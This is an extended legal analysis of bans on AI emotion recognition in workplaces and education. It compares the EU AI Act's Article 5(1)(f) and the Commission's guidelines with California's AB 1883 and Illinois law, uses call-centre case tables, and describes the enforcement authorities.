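The scope of the ban reflects what Parliament and the governments could agree on at least as much as the severity of the harm. Harm alone would hardly justify protecting a call-centre agent ahead of somebody who risks prison or deportation. It did play a part, since work and education were on the Commission's high-risk list from the start because of their effects on people's lives. The ban also applies to state schools and public employers, so governments did not simply exempt themselves. But they kept the technology available for policing and border control, where they had the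 strongest interest in it.

The ban's scope is a poor guide to which uses the EU considers most dangerous, because an exemption may show only that some governments wanted to keep that use legal.

### What the 2026 revision left alone

The AI Act's first major revision, in July 2026, did not change the wording or exceptions of the emotion recognition ban, which is in point (f) of Article 5. Its only changes to Article 5 were to add two prohibitions on AI-generated sexual material and paragraphs that set out their scope.

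The EU kept the ban, but this is only modest evidence that the ban has support. The recitals on Article 5 discuss the new prohibitions and give no reason for keeping the old ones. Most of the lobbying seems to have focused on other provisions. EDRi describes heavy industry pressure over machinery and the high-risk duties, but doesn't mention any attempt to weaken the workplace and education ban.

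Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. Parliament had asked in 2023 for a review at least that often. The annual review would be the obvious occasion to propose extending the ban to police and borders. The 2026 regulation cites the duty to review the list when it explains its additions, but EDRi complains that lawmakers bypassed the Article 112 procedure by putting the new prohibitions in a package meant for simplification. EDRi argues that the choice of what to ban depended on whose experiences attract political and media attention.

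The same package gave authorities more time to use emotion recognition without the high-risk safeguards. Those safeguards now become mandatory in December 2027. Providers and users of systems already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system is intended for public authorities and its design doesn't change significantly. A border authority could therefore use such a system for years before it had to apply the safeguards that were supposed to make a ban unnecessary.

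## What exactly does the EU ban forbid?

The EU ban is a single sentence, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act. It forbids placing on the market, putting into service "for this specific purpose" or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions. It exempts only systems intended for "medical or safety reasons".

A company breaks the ban only if four conditions all hold: it sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system infers emotions; the setting is work or education; and there is no medical or safety reason. The Act explains these conditions only briefly, so companies rely on paragraphs 239 to 270 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) ("the Guidelines"). The Guidelines are stricter than the ban's wording on some points and more lenient on others.

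### Selling, supplying or using a system

A vendor places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Downloads, cloud services and software built into a device all count. The Act exempts a lot of open-source software, but not systems that fall under a prohibition. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use or starting to use one's own system, in both cases for the system's intended purpose.

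The ban on use covers anything a deployer does with the system, including misuse. An employer that uses software to infer its staff's emotions breaks the ban even if its contract with the vendor forbids that use. People who use a system privately don't have a deployer's duties. The European Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses emotion recognition in private life, though the vendor must still meet the Act's requirements.

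It is harder to say when a vendor has sold a system "to infer emotions", since many programs can do this among other things. A footnote in the Guidelines suggests that the ban covers placing a system on the market if the technology is "capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, the footnote would ban vendors from selling any system with that capability, at least to employers and schools.

Other passages suggest instead that the ban depends on a system's purpose. Recital 44 describes the ban as covering systems "intended to be used to detect the emotional state" of people at work or in education. In its Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where customers will use it. The Commission expects the provider to exclude prohibited uses in its terms and to act if it learns of misuse, but doesn't require it to remove the system's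 ability to infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

The ban does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service (Article 2(8)). A vendor may therefore train a model to detect anger in agents' voices and test it on recordings. Article 2(6) also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

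The Act's rules also apply to testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a town that tests facial recognition in the streets during carnival. The town has to follow the rules even though everyone it wants to identify has volunteered. By the same logic, a vendor that tried its anger detector on agents taking live calls could not avoid the ban by describing the trial as research.

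### What the article leaves out

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use this term. It refers only to systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention identification, intentions or biometric data.

The first omission makes little practical difference. In the Guidelines, the Commission says that a system identifies an emotion by matching a face or voice to an emotion programmed into it beforehand, and infers one by deducing it, for instance using patterns learned from data. Since inferring generally includes identifying, the Commission reads the ban as covering both.

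A more important open question is whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that detects from employees' faces on video calls that they intend to resign. An employee can plan to leave without feeling angry or sad, so a ban limited to emotions might not cover such software. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read the ban as covering intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts this reading, partly because it mistakenly believes that Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions. The recital mentions them when it explains the harm, but the sentence that calls for a ban refers only to people's "emotional state".

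The missing reference to biometric data affects the most employers. If the ban applies to any kind of data, it covers software that scores the mood of employees' emails. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover such software, arguing that it should have a similar scope to the high-risk and disclosure rules, which use the defined term and so require biometric data.

Recital 44 supports the Commission's reading, because it describes the danger as coming from systems that work "on the basis of their biometric data" and explains why "such systems" are harmful at work and in education. The Act's structure supports it too. Outside work and education, the Act doesn't treat software that infers emotions from text as emotion recognition, so no emotion-specific rules apply to it. It would be strange if the same software became illegal when used in an office.

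The first argument against the Commission is that the legislators had a defined term but used different words, which usually suggests that they meant something different. The argument about employers' power also applies as much to written messages as to voices. And the Commission reads "emotions" broadly to protect workers, but takes a narrow view of which data counts.

The Commission probably has the better case, but its Guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court might do so if an employer challenged a fine and the national court referred the question. Until then, a company that analyses its employees' messages is relying on the Commission's opinion of what the law means.

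### A broader definition than in data protection law

The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. Article 3(34) defines this as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" and relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar definition but also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person.

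Emotion recognition rarely needs to identify anyone. Software can score frustration from measurements of pitch and pace that may be too coarse to tell one speaker from another. These measurements are biometric data under the AI Act's definition, but perhaps not under the GDPR's. If the ban used the GDPR's definition, a vendor might avoid it by reducing each voice to a few numbers that don't identify the speaker.

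The doubt comes from Recital 14 (in the European Commission's online edition), which says that the AI Act's notion of biometric data should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for disregarding this recital when it chose the broader definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has since cited the same recital to support the view that the definition isn't limited to systems that identify people. The recital's second sentence lists emotion recognition, alongside identification, among the things that biometric data make possible. This is a good reading of the definition, because an identification requirement would exclude many of the systems that the Act defines as emotion recognition, and the harm they do has nothing to do with identification.

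The mismatch can still leave workers with less protection under privacy law. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, and data about emotions may not qualify. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority treated the results of the bank's voice analysis as ordinary personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Data from a recording can therefore count as biometric under the AI Act without getting special protection under the GDPR.

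### Smiles, boredom and typed words

*Recital 18* gives examples of emotions, such as happiness, anger, shame, satisfaction and amusement. The list isn't exhaustive, and a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion something else, such as an "angry attitude". The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, unless somebody uses that to identify or infer an emotion.

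Detecting a smile therefore does not count as inferring an emotion. Under the Guidelines, a broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. But software does infer an emotion if it concludes from a frown, or from the lack of a smile, that an employee is unhappy or angry with customers.

The difficult case lies between these examples. Suppose a supermarket counts its cashiers' smiles and a manager decides that those with low counts are unhappy. The software has only detected expressions, and the manager has inferred the emotion. Recital 18 refers to expressions "used for" inferring emotions, which could cover this case. *Teaching without emotions*, a commentary on the ban in education, argues that detection and inference are hard to separate once somebody uses the output to draw conclusions about a person's inner state. If courts disagree, employers could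 infer emotions from the output themselves and get much the same result.

Fatigue and boredom are just as hard to separate. An employer may use a camera to detect that a driver is tired, but normally may not measure whether employees are bored. Drooping eyelids and a wandering gaze could mean either. Two vendors could sell almost the same software, one with a "fatigue" score and one with a "boredom" score, and normally only the second would be banned at work. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that telling physical states from emotions would require analyzing each case in detail, and that the Commission doesn't say whether a mood is an emotion.

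The ban covers software that infers employees' emotions from the rhythm of their keystrokes, because that rhythm is biometric data, but on the Commission's reading it doesn't cover software that infers emotions from the words they type. An employee who types an angry message produces both kinds of data, and the words are probably more revealing. An obvious way for vendors to adapt their products is to analyse the words instead.

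The ban allows a university to track students' eyes during online exams to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, because the software infers where they are looking, not how they feel. If the software also detects anxiety, the university breaks the ban.

The Commission says that schools may not infer pupils' "interest and attention". Attention is not obviously an emotion, so this seems stricter than the text of the ban. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule on exams, since a teacher who knows where a pupil is looking has a fair idea of whether the pupil is paying attention.

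### At work and in education

The Commission defines the workplace as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an employer or another organisation, including shops, cars, building sites and video calls. The definition covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people. The Commission also includes job candidates, with some support from Recital 44, which refers to situations "related to" work and education.

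The ban applies even when an employer has good intentions. It covers, for example, software described in the Guidelines that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings to prevent conflict and make colleagues more aware of each other's feelings.

The ban covers public and private education institutions, including vocational schools, that teach people of any age, online or in person. According to the Commission, such institutions can typically issue certificates. The ban also protects applicants. A student may choose to learn Spanish at home with an app that reads her emotions, but a school may not require her to use it.

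The ban does not protect customers, even when they are in somebody else's workplace. A bank, for example, may use cameras to look for signs that a visitor is about to commit a robbery.

Staff often appear in the same recordings. In its supermarket and bank example, the Commission accepts the cameras only if the company makes sure it doesn't track any employees. The Commission is more lenient in paragraph 270, which concerns places such as football stadiums and railway stations. A system that looks for aggressive behaviour in a crowd will also analyse the security guards, and the Commission accepts that the deployer can't completely avoid this. The system stays outside the ban, because its main aim isn't to assess the staff, as long as the deployer takes measures against screening employees and makes sure that they suffer no disadvantage.

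The difference matters to a cashier who stands in front of a shop's camera all day. The Future of Privacy Forum complains that the Guidelines treat such cases only superficially. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for incidental capture, so the Commission is interpreting the ban by its purpose rather than its strict wording.

The Guidelines also allow some uses of emotion recognition in training. A call centre may use it to train its agents if the people responsible for human resources (HR) don't see the results and the results can't affect an agent's assessment or promotion. Drama students may use it in role-play if it has no effect on their grades. But Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training. The agents are at work and the software infers their emotions, so a court could easily find such training illegal.

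The power argument explains both exceptions better than the text does. If the danger is what an employer might do with information about feelings, software is much less dangerous when nobody who makes decisions about a worker can see the results. But workers have to trust the employer to keep training data and personnel data apart. Call-centre software that coaches agents and also sends flags to their supervisors would not qualify for an exception.

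### Medical and safety reasons

The Commission reads the two written exceptions narrowly. Recital 44 gives this reading some support, since it says the ban should not cover systems placed on the market "strictly" for medical or safety reasons, but the article itself doesn't contain the word "strictly".

For therapeutic uses, the Commission requires a medical device with a CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. The Commission's examples of medical reasons also include uses closer to accessibility, such as helping an employee with autism understand colleagues, or helping people who are blind or deaf.

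General wellbeing doesn't count as a medical reason, so an employer may not monitor its staff's stress levels, motivation or job satisfaction, or use software to detect burnout or depression. Although depression is an illness, screening a whole workforce for it would give the employer very sensitive information about people who had never asked for help.

Safety here means protecting life and health. A shop can't use this exception to look for signs that its staff are stealing, because theft threatens only property. But where people work with dangerous machines or chemicals, the employer may measure stress or poor concentration if these would create a specific danger. The employer may not use the data to assess anyone's performance.

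Even then, the European Commission says that the use must be strictly necessary and limited in how long it lasts and how many people it covers. The employer has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and its own business needs don't count as necessity. The Guidelines suggest getting a written expert opinion beforehand. Employment law may also require the employer to consult workers or their representatives.

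Member states may protect workers further. A country could, for example, forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### One call centre, one change at a time

Suppose a call centre in Lisbon buys software that scores its agents' voices for anger and sends the scores to their supervisors. The vendor sells the software for this purpose, and the call centre uses it. Anger is an emotion, the software infers it from biometric data, and the agents are at work. Nobody claims a medical or safety reason. All four conditions hold, so both companies break the ban.

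Each row of the table changes only one fact. The results follow the Commission's reading of the law, which a court might disagree with.

| What changes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software scores only the callers | Outside the ban, but high-risk | Customers are not at work; the call centre must still protect its agents |
| It scores only the agents' written chats | Outside the ban | Typed words are not biometric data |
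| It scores only transcripts of the agents' calls | Unclear | The Guidelines discuss written text, but here software first turns a voice into text |
| It reports only that an agent sounds tired | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| It reports only that an agent raised her voice | Outside the ban, unless someone uses this to infer anger | A raised voice is an obvious expression |
| Only the agent sees her scores, for training | Allowed | The scores can't affect how the employer treats her |
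| It looks for signs of burnout | Forbidden | Monitoring wellbeing is not a medical reason |
| The agents are freelancers | Forbidden | The workplace includes self-employed people |
| The vendor sells a general voice-analysis tool and forbids its use on staff | The call centre breaks the ban; the vendor probably doesn't | Use includes misuse, and the vendor has excluded it |
| The vendor is still testing the software on old recordings | Exempt | The Act doesn't cover development before release |

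Most of these cases could use the same model, so an inspector could not tell from the software alone whether the call centre was breaking the law.

The result for written chats is the least secure, because it depends on the Commission's reading that the article covers only systems that use biometric data. If the Court of Justice rejected that reading, scoring the agents' chats would be as illegal as scoring their voices.

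### What applies outside the ban

Emotion recognition systems outside the ban normally count as high-risk, including those that employers and schools use under the medical and safety exceptions. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions and oversee the system, and in some cases must assess its effect on fundamental rights.

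Postponing these duties until December 2027 also affects the workplace. An employer that measures stress in people who work with dangerous machines must still comply with data protection and employment law, but for now many of the detailed safeguards for such systems appear only in non-binding guidelines.

The duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says that people must get this information by the time they are first exposed. The duty covers children, and it applies whether the software analyses people live or from recordings. For example, a game studio could tell players in a message before the game starts that it records their faces to capture their emotions.

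The notice can be very short. The AI Act doesn't require the deployer to explain why it is using the system, although data protection law may. Giving notice also doesn't make an illegal use lawful, so an employer can't avoid the ban by telling its staff that software is reading their emotions.

Shops and advertisers may generally use customers' emotions to choose which advertisements to show them. But other prohibitions in Article 5 can make a system illegal in any setting if it manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

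The Commission's transparency guidelines refer readers to its guidelines on high-risk systems, published as a draft on 19 May 2026, for the meaning of "emotion recognition system". The draft largely repeats the 2025 reading of the definition, including the distinctions between typed words and typing rhythm, smiles and happiness, and emotions and fatigue. This gives companies more reason to expect that regulators will apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, though the draft is no more binding than the 2025 guidelines.

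The draft also adds examples of emotion recognition, including a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" to predict a fight and a smartwatch that tells its wearer she seems sad, even if nobody else sees the result. Companion chatbots are not high-risk as such, but they might be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

Whether a crowd-monitoring system counts as emotion recognition can depend on whether it analyses individuals. In 2025, the European Commission said that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd doesn't infer the emotions of any particular person. In the Commission's 2026 draft, a concert venue's system counts as emotion recognition because it analyses individuals' faces, voices and movements to judge the mood of the audience. A venue could use either system to send guards to the same place for the same reason.

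The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter article *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) still described the document as a draft on 3 September. By then, companies had been required to disclose emotion recognition for a month, but the Commission had not yet finalized its detailed explanation of the term.

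## How do California and other jurisdictions draw the line?

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which forbids California employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer how their employees feel. It was one of four laws on AI at work that he signed that day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Another, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

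AB 1883 bans using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data (measurements of the activity of someone's nervous system). The final text sets no starting date. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, as the law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date for AB 1883. The ban is therefore not yet in force as of early December 2026.

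California's ban applies regardless of the kind of data collected. The state defines a "workplace surveillance tool" as any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. The ban therefore covers software that scores the mood of employees' emails, whereas the European Commission reads the EU's ban as covering only biometric data.

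### From a technology to a practice, by way of a capability

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan's bill began as a ban on a technology. In March 2026, it prohibited surveillance tools that incorporated "emotion recognition technology". According to the Assembly labour committee's analysis, the bill defined this as AI that analyses a worker's "biometric data and physical state" to infer, predict or modify the worker's emotional and behavioural state. The examples of such data were facial expressions, tone of voice, gait, heart rate and skin conductance. That version would not have covered written messages, and the Commission reads the EU's ban in much the same way.

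The April amendments deleted this definition and instead prohibited employers from using a surveillance tool to "make inferences about an individual's emotional state". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the amendments as tightening the bill. But because the new wording didn't mention biometric data, it also extended the ban on inferring emotions to emails and chats.

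The bill changed again on 2 July and came close to a rule about capability. The new draft would have prohibited employers from using surveillance tools whose AI was "capable of" recognising or inferring emotions. On 21 August, the Senate replaced "capable of" with "for".

The difference matters to an employer whose call software can score emotions but who has switched that feature off:

| Draft | What the employer may not use | Software with the emotion feature switched off |
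|---|---|---|
| March | A tool that incorporates emotion recognition technology | Forbidden |
| April | A tool to make inferences about emotional state | Allowed |
| July | A tool whose AI is capable of inferring emotional state | Probably forbidden |
| August (final) | A tool that uses AI on employees for inferring emotional state | Allowed |

Legislators don't seem to have considered the last change important. The Senate's floor analysis describes the August amendments as a switch from "workers" to "employees", some new definitions, and "technical and conforming changes". The summary prepared for the Assembly's final vote still described a ban on tools "capable of" inferring emotions. An employee's lawyer could cite that summary in court, but the law no longer contains the phrase.

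Even the July draft would have banned only an employer's use of such tools on its workers, not the capability itself. Companies could still have built and sold the tools.

The final wording leaves open the smaller question of whether an employer breaks the law if the emotion feature is running but no manager ever looks at the scores. The employer might be complying if "for" describes what the employer wants from the tool, but is breaking the law if it describes what the tool uses AI to do. The official summary at the top of the law supports the second reading, because it refers to a tool that "uses artificial intelligence to" recognise emotions. That reading is also easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a feature is on more easily than what a manager intended.

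California's law also doesn't define "emotional state", though it defines seven other terms, including "employ" and "public prosecutor". In Europe, a recital and the Commission's guidelines at least distinguish emotions such as anger from physical states such as fatigue, and a smile from happiness. California employers have no such guidance on whether the "stress" or "low engagement" their software reports counts as an emotional state.

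### What the cities and counties feared

Local governments were among the bill's most persistent opponents. They argued that a court could read it as a ban on routine equipment, because security cameras, key fobs, ID badges, GPS trackers and chat platforms such as Slack passively collect data about workers. In April, their main worry was a clause on workers engaged in legally protected activity. Business groups, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, objected that a security camera, for example, cannot turn itself off during a strike.

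The committee replied that the April amendments had dealt with many of these concerns, because employers would lose only some "narrow, overly invasive" uses of their technology. It rejected the suggestion that the bill was about science fiction, pointing out that companies already sold tools they claimed could read emotions and brain activity. It called the accuracy of these tools an open question.

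The July amendments removed the clause about protected activity. They also removed bans on inferring a worker's religion, disability or other protected status, on making inferences from a worker's gait, and on using facial recognition to make inferences for dismissal or discipline. That left the ban on inferring emotions and collecting neural data.

The final text gives little support to the fear about badges and key fobs. A key fob counts as a surveillance tool under the law's broad definition, but it doesn't infer anyone's emotions. Slack also counts as one, and a city may use it as long as it doesn't use AI to infer from messages which employees are unhappy.

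Cameras are a more serious problem. The Assembly's analysis of the May draft warns that an employer might face enforcement for using a security camera with AI that can detect a person's "unease". It also predicts that the state prison system will have much higher compliance costs than other agencies. A county might buy such a camera to spot threatening visitors at a benefits office, where it would also film the clerks all day. The Commission's guidelines allow some incidental analysis of staff in crowded places. AB 1883 has no equivalent, so the county would have to exclude its clerks from the analysis or rely on the law's unclear provision about safety.

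Both opponents and supporters sometimes described provisions that were no longer in the bill. In late August, legislators were still reading Fresno County's objection to lawsuits by employees and to penalties of "$500 per employee for each violation", although the April amendments had deleted "per employee" and the August amendments had already removed the employees' right to sue. On the supporters' side, the Senate's last analysis quoted Bryan as saying that the bill prohibited tools that infer immigration status or the likelihood of unionising, which it no longer did.

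The unions therefore won much less than they had asked for. Perceptyx's proposed "union vulnerability index", one of the unions' main examples, would probably be legal under AB 1883 if it predicted support for a union without inferring emotions. SB 947 partly fills this gap by forbidding employers to use an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). But that wording seems to require the employer to act on the prediction, so an employer that only compiled the index might not break either law.

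Supporters did get a law that covers public employers and small companies. California's general privacy law applies only to for-profit companies that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above $25 million. Oakland Privacy considered this reason enough for a separate workplace law. Opponents also asked the state to override local rules, but cities and counties may still give employees equal or greater protection.

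### Does safety excuse emotion recognition?

Section 1581(b) is the most weakly drafted part of AB 1883. It lets an employer monitor staff with a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the main ban. Lawyers can read this wording in two ways.

On the broad reading, safety is an exception, so an employer may infer employees' emotions for safety and may use other surveillance tools for any purpose. On the narrow reading, the condition at the end also applies to safety tools, so an employer may use a camera to prevent accidents but may not infer emotions for any reason.

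The April version of the bill clearly allowed a surveillance tool for safety only if it "does not incorporate artificial intelligence that makes inferences or predictions" based on, among other things, a worker's emotions. The July amendments replaced that condition with the present wording.

Commentators already disagree about what the law allows. Barnes & Thornburg read it narrowly, saying employers may use surveillance tools for safety if the ban doesn't cover them. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that the law would let employers use such tools to ensure safety.

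The grammar favours the broad reading, because the condition follows "or otherwise" and seems to apply only to those other uses. The deletion of the April condition and the official summary of the July draft, which described use "to ensure safety" as exempt, also support this reading. But the summary of the next draft, in August, dropped safety from the list of exemptions, even though the provision itself stayed the same. The law's separate section on exemptions covers only aviation, defence and similar work. A court that wanted to protect employees could reasonably conclude that section 1581(b) only confirms for employers that ordinary safety cameras remain legal.

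The answer matters because employers can describe a lot of monitoring as safety. A warehouse might measure anger to prevent fights, or a hospital might measure stress to prevent mistakes. The European Commission's guidelines attach strict conditions to the EU's safety exception, while California's exception has none if the broad reading is right.

The provision also determines whether employers can use some tools that have little to do with emotions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the SmartCap, which measures the brain waves of miners and other workers to detect fatigue. Its seller markets it as a safety device and stores the data in the cloud, but the employer owns the data. Because the cap measures brain activity directly, it collects neural data. On the narrow reading, a California mine cannot use it even to stop a truck driver from falling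 asleep at the wheel.

### Employees, applicants and pupils

The bill originally protected independent contractors as well as employees. Business groups objected that contractors usually do a specific job for a limited time, under a contract that sets the terms of the work. The legislature removed contractors from the bill on 13 August.

Employers can't avoid the ban by calling someone a contractor, though. AB 1883 defines "employ" as to "engage, suffer, or permit to work". In its 2018 *Dynamex* decision, the California Supreme Court read similar words in the state's wage rules broadly, presuming that workers are employees unless the company passes a three-part test. A delivery driver who isn't a contractor under that kind of test would have a good argument that AB 1883 protects her. The law also counts a business as an employer if it gets its workers through a labour contractor, so a warehouse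 can't avoid the ban by leaving the monitoring of agency staff to the agency.

Job applicants are probably outside the ban, because it defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", and an applicant isn't employed yet. An earlier surveillance bill, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, expressly included a "job applicant" in its definition of "worker", so California lawmakers knew how to cover applicants. The last amendments to AB 1883 also removed control over "access to work or job opportunities" from the definition of an employer.

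This leaves out the screening of outside job candidates, one of the uses where people have the least choice. Imentiv AI, a Cupertino start-up that offers to read candidates' emotions in interviews, can probably keep selling that service to California employers, at least for outside candidates. An employee who applies for a promotion is still an employee, so it could be illegal to use the software on her but legal to use it on an outside candidate for the same job. Applicants to larger companies have rights under the general privacy law, such as the right to see and correct their data, but these don't stop an employer from inferring their emotions.

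AB 1883 doesn't protect pupils, because it applies to school districts only as employers. The law bars a district from using AI to infer that a teacher is frustrated, but not from using software on the same laptop to infer that her pupils are bored. This difference doesn't follow from the power argument. The simplest explanation is that unions sponsored the bill and its author wrote it as an amendment to the Labor Code.

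### Defence work and the $500 penalty

In May, the legislature added an exemption for federal work that involves developing aircraft for the national airspace, or products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption applies only if the surveillance tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, a federal regulation or a binding federal contract. California has many aerospace companies, so the exemption would be much broader without this condition. A rocket company could infer its engineers' emotions if a Pentagon contract required it, but not merely because it builds rockets.

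An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. Nobody knows yet what counts as one violation. Barnes & Thornburg warn that the total could rise quickly if the authorities count each employee, use or incident separately. For a call centre that scores the voices of 200 agents on 250 working days, the maximum would be:

- $500 if the whole programme is one violation
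- $100,000 if each agent counts once
- $25 million if each agent counts once a day.

Almost any company could easily pay the first figure, but the last could bankrupt a small one. Employers can argue for the lower figures because "per employee" was removed in April. But an inference about one agent's emotions on one day seems to be a violation by itself.

The August amendments also removed the private right of action, which would have let workers and their unions sue for damages. Public prosecutors and the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, can still bring cases and ask for punitive damages.

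Yet the final text still provides that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover either a statutory penalty, paid to the employee, or a civil penalty. This wording may be left over from earlier drafts, but it may also matter, because California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for civil penalties on behalf of themselves, their colleagues and the state when an employer violates the Labor Code. The Senate Appropriations Committee mentioned that law in its analysis of AB 1883, and AB 1883 does not expressly exclude it. Employees may therefore have lost the right to sue for their own damages but kept a way to sue for penalties. Employers will argue that the legislature meant to end all lawsuits by employees.

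### Five cases in Europe and California

The table compares how the two bans treat the same conduct. The EU column follows the European Commission's reading, and the California column follows the most natural reading of the final text.

| Case | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| An employer scores employees' written chats for anger | Outside the ban, because typed words are not biometric data | Forbidden |
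| An employer infers outside job candidates' emotions from video interviews | Forbidden | Probably outside the ban, because candidates are not employees |
| A school infers pupils' moods from their webcams | Forbidden | Outside the ban |
| A mine uses a brain-wave cap that detects only fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state | Forbidden, unless the safety provision is an exception |
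| A vendor sells software made to score agents' voices for anger, and a call centre uses it on its employees | Both break the ban | Only the call centre breaks the ban |

California's law covers more kinds of data, while the EU's covers more people and also binds the companies that make and sell the tools. A multinational company that wanted one policy for both places would have to follow the stricter rule on each point, giving up some tools that only California allows and some that only the EU allows.

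The last row matters most for stopping a technology from spreading. The EU can act against a vendor before any employer has installed the product, while California has to wait until an employer uses it and then find that employer.

### Illinois: a ban in therapy and consent in interviews

Illinois's ban applies to a specific profession. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states, make independent therapeutic decisions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work.

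Illinois almost reverses the EU's approach. The AI Act lets even employers use emotion recognition for medical reasons, on the view that a medical purpose makes the inference more acceptable. Illinois forbids software from inferring emotions in therapy, where clients come to talk about their feelings. The power argument explains this ban less well than the worry that software will misread clients or replace the therapist's own judgement, because a therapist normally gains little from using information against a client.

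Illinois relies on consent for job interviews. Under its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, an employer that wants AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews must tell them beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their agreement. The act doesn't single out emotions, so an employer could assess an applicant's enthusiasm from her face if she agreed, and she might well agree because she wants the job. California's ban, AB 1883, probably doesn't cover outside applicants, so it wouldn't give them even the notice that Illinois requires.

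### Where the law requires detection

Some laws require software that infers a person's state. The EU's vehicle safety regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have systems that assess the driver's alertness and warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted. Many of these drivers are at work. The EU requires this monitoring even though the Commission says that schools may not use AI to infer pupils' attention from biometric data.

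The vehicle regulation avoids most of the conflict by controlling where the data go. The systems must work as a closed loop, keep no more data than they need, delete the data immediately after processing and give third parties no access. A lorry driver gets a warning when she is tired, but the required system doesn't send her employer a record. A fatigue cap that sends its readings to the employer does a similar job without that protection.

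Chatbot laws provide an example closer to emotion recognition. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators of chatbots that simulate a personal relationship ("AI companions") to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for such conversations, including referrals to crisis services.

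California law may treat the same AI model analyzing the same words differently depending on where it is used. If a woman writes to a companion chatbot that she can't go on, the chatbot's operator must have a way to respond. But if she writes this to a colleague on the company's chat platform, and her employer uses AI to search messages for despair, the employer may be breaking AB 1883, unless the search counts as ensuring safety.

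The two rules conflict less than they seem to. The chatbot laws mainly concern what users express, so operators don't have to guess at feelings users hide. The result also goes to the user as an offer of help, rather than to someone who decides their pay.

These laws still limit how far a ban on the underlying ability could go. New York and California now require chatbot operators to respond to suicidal users, which would be much harder if a state forbade companies to develop software that recognises distress in written messages.

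## Who enforces the bans, and what have they done so far?

National authorities in the EU gained clear powers to enforce the ban on emotion recognition only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the ban took effect. Before that date, data protection authorities in Hungary and Italy had used privacy and labour law to act against software that infers emotions at work.

### Who can investigate and fine

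The AI Act's enforcement system comes from product safety law. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of body that takes dangerous toys and chargers off the shelves. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can monitor AI systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a union or campaign group, may complain to them.

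The European Commission's AI Office enforces the bans when one company provides both an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it, and when a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National authorities handle everything else, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So a complaint about ordinary call-centre software would normally go to a national authority, while one about an assistant Google built on its own Gemini model would go to the AI Office.

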